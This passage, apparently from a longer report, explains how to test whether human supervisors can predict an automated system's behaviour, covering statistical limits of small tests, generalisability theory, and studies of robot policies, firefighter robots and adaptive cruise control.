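| Pallet too low for the sensor | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected overall score | | 97% | 90% |

Both overall scores look good, but a worker about to walk into an aisle where a low pallet is lying depends on a supervisor who is right about such pallets only one time in five.

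### What thirty right answers prove

Suppose a supervisor answers thirty questions and gets them all right. If the supervisor's true error rate is e, and the tester drew the scenarios independently and at random, the probability of a perfect score is

(1 − e)³⁰

If a supervisor's error rate is e, the chance of thirty right answers out of thirty is (1 − e)^30, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 0.095. A tester who sees thirty right answers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the supervisor's error rate is no higher than about 10 per cent. When all n answers are right, this limit is about 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 right answers in a row. A single mistake among the thirty raises the limit from 10 to about 15 per cent.

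The calculation works only if the tester draws the scenarios at random from those the operator will meet. If an engineer picks thirty scenarios by hand, thirty right answers put no limit on the error rate in other situations. The engineer will probably pick situations considered while designing the robot, and the operator's training may well have covered the same ones. The result also holds only while the conditions assumed in the questions, such as the lighting and the software version, stay the same.

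To draw scenarios at random, the tester needs a list of them. The robot's log of obstacles from the past six months is a reasonable start, but the robot logs only what its sensor detects. A low pallet might appear as an unexplained bump, or not at all.

A random sample can miss rare dangers even when it is drawn from a complete list. If one obstacle in 200 is too low for the sensor, a random draw of thirty has an 86 per cent chance of including no low obstacles. A supervisor who is wrong about every low obstacle and right about everything else will usually get full marks. This supervisor's overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, so the 10 per cent limit is correct. But a robot that meets forty obstacles a day will meet a low one about every five days.

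### How many scenarios it takes to compare operators

A manager may want to know which of two supervisors understands the robot better. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, estimates how well a ranking based on one set of questions would hold for another set from the same pool. If every operator answers the same scenarios, the coefficient is

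V(person) / [V(person) + V(person × scenario) / n]

V(person) is the variance between operators in their average score over all possible scenarios. V(person × scenario) is the variance that arises because operators are good at different scenarios. For example, one supervisor may know how the robot handles pallets while another knows when it goes to charge. In practice this term also includes variance from lucky guesses and lapses of attention. n is the number of scenarios.

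Suppose each answer is scored 1 or 0, V(person) is 0.02 and V(person × scenario) is 0.18. Operators' long-run averages then have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so some operators do better overall than others.

| Number of scenarios | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.8 |
| 81 | 0.9 |

The coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between two tests of the same length that use different scenarios. With nine scenarios, the correlation is only 0.5, so the best supervisor on one test could easily be average on the other. Asking four questions about each of nine pallets would be worse than using thirty-six different scenarios, because the extra questions would mostly measure the same gaps in knowledge again.

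A tester needs more scenarios to compare supervisors with a pass mark, or with colleagues who answered different questions, because the difficulty of the scenarios then matters as well. The tester adds the variance in difficulty to V(person × scenario) before dividing by n. If the variance in difficulty is 0.03, nine scenarios give 0.46 and thirty-six give 0.77.

A tester can estimate the variances with a trial in which every operator answers the same scenarios. Edgar and colleagues calculated a consistency index of −0.01 for their firefighters. This index is usually an estimate of the same coefficient. Because the value was so close to zero, adding more statements of the same kind would probably have done little to help rank the firefighters.

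The coefficient can be low even when operators understand the robot well. If every supervisor has taken the same course and predicts the robot correctly 95 per cent of the time, V(person) is close to zero, and so is the coefficient. The test can't rank these supervisors because they barely differ in how well they predict the robot.

### Watching a robot in one room and predicting it in another

All these calculations assume that new situations come from the same pool as the tested ones. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they don't. The researchers trained a program to reach a goal in a simple grid with four connected rooms. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained, but usually failed when it started in another room.

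Participants recruited online watched ten videos of the program, then saw it start in the room where it usually failed. From three videos, they had to choose the one that showed what it really did next. Each person answered ten questions, and there were ten people in each of three groups:

| Videos that people had watched | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the training room | 4% |
| Runs from the training room with the moments when the program was most certain what to do | 15% |
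| Runs that continued from random places anywhere in the grid | 36% |

People who had watched random runs from the training room did far worse than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. One of the wrong videos always showed a success, and they probably chose it because they had learned that the program reaches its goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed a program that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. These people would probably have found questions about the training room easy, so a high score there would not have predicted how they did in the other room.

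In a second task, other participants predicted whether a program would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. The three groups were right 63, 64 and 69 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between them. Each program could succeed from only one room, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

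The experiment changed only where the program started. Frost and colleagues expect their more varied videos to help with some other changes, such as a missing section of wall that hardly affects how the program represents the room. They don't expect the videos to help if the program's actions have different effects everywhere. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who has seen the warehouse robot in every aisle may predict what it will do in a rearranged warehouse, but not on a wet floor where its wheels slip.

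### From short exercises to a tunnel accident

Realistic scenarios take a long time to stage, so testers would like to replace some of them with short exercises. *Predicting performance and situation awareness of robot operators in complex situations* (2012), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a trial of this idea with firefighters. The firefighters first used a robot in several "unit tasks", simple exercises that each cover one part of the job. They then used the same robot in a realistic search-and-rescue mission after a staged tunnel accident.

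Firefighters' performance in an object-detection exercise partly predicted how well they did in the tunnel and how aware they were of collisions. This is encouraging, but age had a major effect on both the exercises and the mission. If younger firefighters are better at most tasks involving robots, that alone could explain the link. Checking whether the exercise still predicts performance among firefighters of the same age would help to settle this. The result also concerns perception more than projection.

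This could save a lot of time. Smets (2012) describes a similar evaluation in which the tunnel mission alone took 30 to 40 minutes, so nine missions would take four and a half to six hours. Testers can ask many questions during one mission, but all of them concern the same tunnel and accident.

### Limits that drivers never meet

Operators may go for months without seeing some of a robot's limits. Studies of adaptive cruise control have examined how operators' knowledge of these limits changes during that time. The system keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to follow a vehicle ahead, but it may fail to detect a stopped car or a motorcycle near the edge of the lane.

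In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers' learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours on the road. However, limits they had read about but not experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. A driver could so answer a question about motorcycles correctly in the first week and wrongly in the eighth, even if nothing had gone wrong in between.

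An earlier simulator experiment, described in the doctoral project *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, found similar fading. Fifty-one drivers made three drives within six weeks. One group had read a description of the system that included problems that never occurred. These problems tended to disappear from the drivers' mental models, and by the second drive the drivers were less wary in the situations where they had read that problems could occur. The researchers measured wariness by how much of a distracting visual task the drivers did, assuming that people who expect trouble do less of it.

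It is sensible for drivers to forget a false warning, but they can't tell one from a real limit that they haven't met yet, and they seem to forget both. The road study is the more worrying of the two because the limits in the manual were real, although the study had only 15 drivers and one route.

A longer study found no such decline on average. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took the same test six times in six months. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three scenarios, such as two cars ahead on a bend. For each scenario, the owners described how their own car would behave and why.

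Average scores on questions about the system's limits rose from 57.5 to 65.9 per cent, but the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Scores on its normal functions stayed at just under 90 per cent. The drivers' confidence rose significantly, from 71 to 84 per cent of the maximum (p < 0.001). By the end, 12 drivers were very confident but got only 67 per cent of the answers right.

The two road studies' results may differ because Beggiato's drivers started by reading about the limits and so had more to forget, while Carney's drivers mostly learned by trial and error. Taking the same test repeatedly may also have reminded them that the limits existed.

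#### From answers to reactions

Carney and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted what drivers did. After six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to react to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car drifting towards the hard shoulder. Their scores did not significantly predict how quickly they braked or steered in any of the three situations. With only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

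The researchers then added data from an earlier experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*. The researchers had used screening and training to create two groups among its 78 drivers, one with a good understanding of the system and one with a poor understanding. In the combined data, people with higher scores reacted sooner in all three situations.

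This is good evidence that drivers who know the system well react sooner than those who know very little, but weaker evidence that the test can distinguish between ordinary owners. Including two groups at opposite extremes makes a correlation stronger, and the training may have prepared people for these situations in ways that the test didn't measure. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, another simulator study of driving automation, found that better knowledge did not necessarily lead to better driving.

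### When the robot changes

An operator's score can also go out of date when the robot changes. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people who supervised cars with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, noticed that software updates had changed how it drove, and they needed time to adjust. One driver had learned through long use to predict "what it's going to do most of the time", but an update can make such predictions wrong.

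It is possible to estimate how much damage an update does to a score. Suppose an operator predicts the robot correctly in a share a of situations, and the update changes the right answer in a share c of them. If the operator doesn't notice the update and keeps giving the same answers, their new score will lie between

a − c and a + c

with limits of 0 and 100 per cent. It will be at the bottom of this range if every change affects a situation that the operator used to get right, and at the top if the update happens to make the robot do what the operator wrongly expected. For example, a supervisor who scored 90 per cent before an update that changes 8 per cent of the answers will now score between 82 and 98 per cent. One who knew the old policy perfectly will score exactly 92 per cent.

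The tester can estimate c without questioning anyone, by running the old and new software in the same simulated scenarios and comparing the two answer keys. If the answers are identical in 300 scenarios drawn at random, c is probably below 1 per cent. If the robot varies from run to run, the tester has to compare how often it takes each action. The tester then needs to ask the supervisors new questions only about the situations where the answers differ. A small c can still matter a great deal, for example if the only change is that the robot no longer waits before it turns into another aisle.

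A robot that keeps learning has no set release date to prompt a retest. Habibian and colleagues point out that watching such a robot repeatedly can reveal only parts of what it has learned. The tester could save a copy of the robot's policy every week and compare it with the version used in the supervisors' last test. Comparing each copy only with the previous week's could miss small changes that add up to a large one over several months.

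*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) proposes that long-term evaluations of automated cars include changes in what the car can do and check whether drivers recognise its new limits. It also recommends keeping records that link changes in drivers' behaviour to software versions. In a warehouse, this would mean storing the robot's software version with every supervisor's score.

### Tasks that nobody has tested

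The owner of a general-purpose robot can ask it to do almost anything, so a test can't be drawn from a complete list of situations. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people judge such requests. They presented the success rate for the requested task as the robot's own estimate, and the rate for a similar task as the result of earlier attempts.

The researchers counted participants who agreed that they were confident of success as predicting success, and everyone else as predicting failure, rather than asking them for a prediction directly. By this measure, only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved predictions. Participants who had it were right 61.9 per cent of the time.

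That is a poor result. The videos showed successes at the robot's real rate, which averaged about 66 per cent, so someone who always predicted success would have been right about that often. The scoring may partly explain the result, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. But people were also too optimistic when they expressed the most confidence, since the average estimated success rate in those cases was only about 76 per cent.

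The "estimates" were also better than a real robot could give, because the researchers took them from the robot's actual results. A robot that has never tried a task would have to estimate its chances another way, and any error would make its owner's predictions worse.

Seeing success rates for similar tasks did not significantly improve participants' predictions, although 84 per cent of them called the rates useful. Nineteen participants pointed out that the rates' value depends on how similar the tasks are. One said they would "disregard the information and just use my gut" if the tasks weren't similar enough. A robot that can put a can in a refrigerator may still drop a bottle. In the study, three members of the researchers' laboratory judged which tasks were most alike by the skills they required, but owners would have to judge this themselves.

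A failure can have different consequences in different places even if it is equally likely in each. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university building. One worried about a can falling on the ceramic tiles at home. To find out whether owners can use such a robot safely, a tester should therefore ask what would happen if it failed in their own kitchen, as well as how often it would fail.

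### Choosing what to test

Testing a random sample of situations lets the tester estimate how often an operator will be wrong in everyday work, but it will usually miss rare dangers. The tester can instead choose critical cases, in which a wrong prediction could hurt someone, or boundary cases, which lie just on either side of the point where the robot changes its action. For the warehouse robot, two boundary cases would be a pallet slightly too low for the sensor to detect and one just high enough. A supervisor with only a vague idea of the sensor's height could predict what the robot will do with most pallets but would struggle with these two.

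Testing critical and boundary cases reveals more about particular gaps in knowledge, but the score no longer estimates the everyday error rate. The tester also has to know where the dangers and boundaries are. With a learned policy, the tester could look for boundaries by varying one condition at a time in a simulator until the robot's action changes, but this would find boundaries only for the conditions they thought to vary. In Frost and colleagues' experiment, the moments when the program was most certain came only from the training room, and seeing them did not prepare people for the other room.

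There is some evidence that rare cases are also good for training. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes an experiment in which 16 drivers used adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group faced only routine problems, such as slow vehicles ahead. The other also faced rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes, and understood the system better than the first group after every session. The first group needed four sessions to reach the level the second group reached after one. The experiment was small, and the advantage would be less impressive if the test covered the same rare problems that the second group had just seen.

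A tester can use both randomly drawn scenarios and scenarios chosen because they are dangerous, as long as the scores are kept separate. For example, a supervisor could answer thirty questions about situations drawn at random from the robot's log and ten about low pallets and other known dangers. The first score would estimate the supervisor's everyday accuracy. A single wrong answer in the second set could justify more training, whatever the first score was.

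A tester can cover more situations with fewer questions by asking about principles. Instead of asking about a pallet, a ladder and a box separately, the tester asks what determines whether the robot stops. A supervisor who answers "whether there is something solid at the height of its sensor" can work out how the robot will respond to objects that were not in the test. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, gives an example of why it matters whether people know the reason for a robot's behavior. A robot has told a person that it will probably fail to pick up a large screw. The person correctly expects it to fail but thinks that standing the screw upright would help, when the screw is simply too big for the gripper.

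Someone who knows a principle may still not apply it during a busy shift. A tester can check this by adding a few scenarios with unfamiliar objects. Knowing the principle also helps only if the robot follows it. A programmed robot may do so reliably, but a robot with a learned policy might stop for every pallet in its training data and still drive into a blue one. A supervisor who had learned the principle would then confidently give the wrong answer.

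Retesting is the only one of these methods that can detect forgetting, but it takes supervisors away from their work. It also requires new scenarios, because people may remember the answers to the old ones. Each test also reminds supervisors of the limits it asks about. These reminders are useful for safety, and Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic ones for drivers, but they make the results harder to interpret, because supervisors who take regular tests may remember more than those who don't. To measure what supervisors remember without reminders, the tester could divide them into groups, leave a different limit out of each group's regular tests, and ask about it only after several months.
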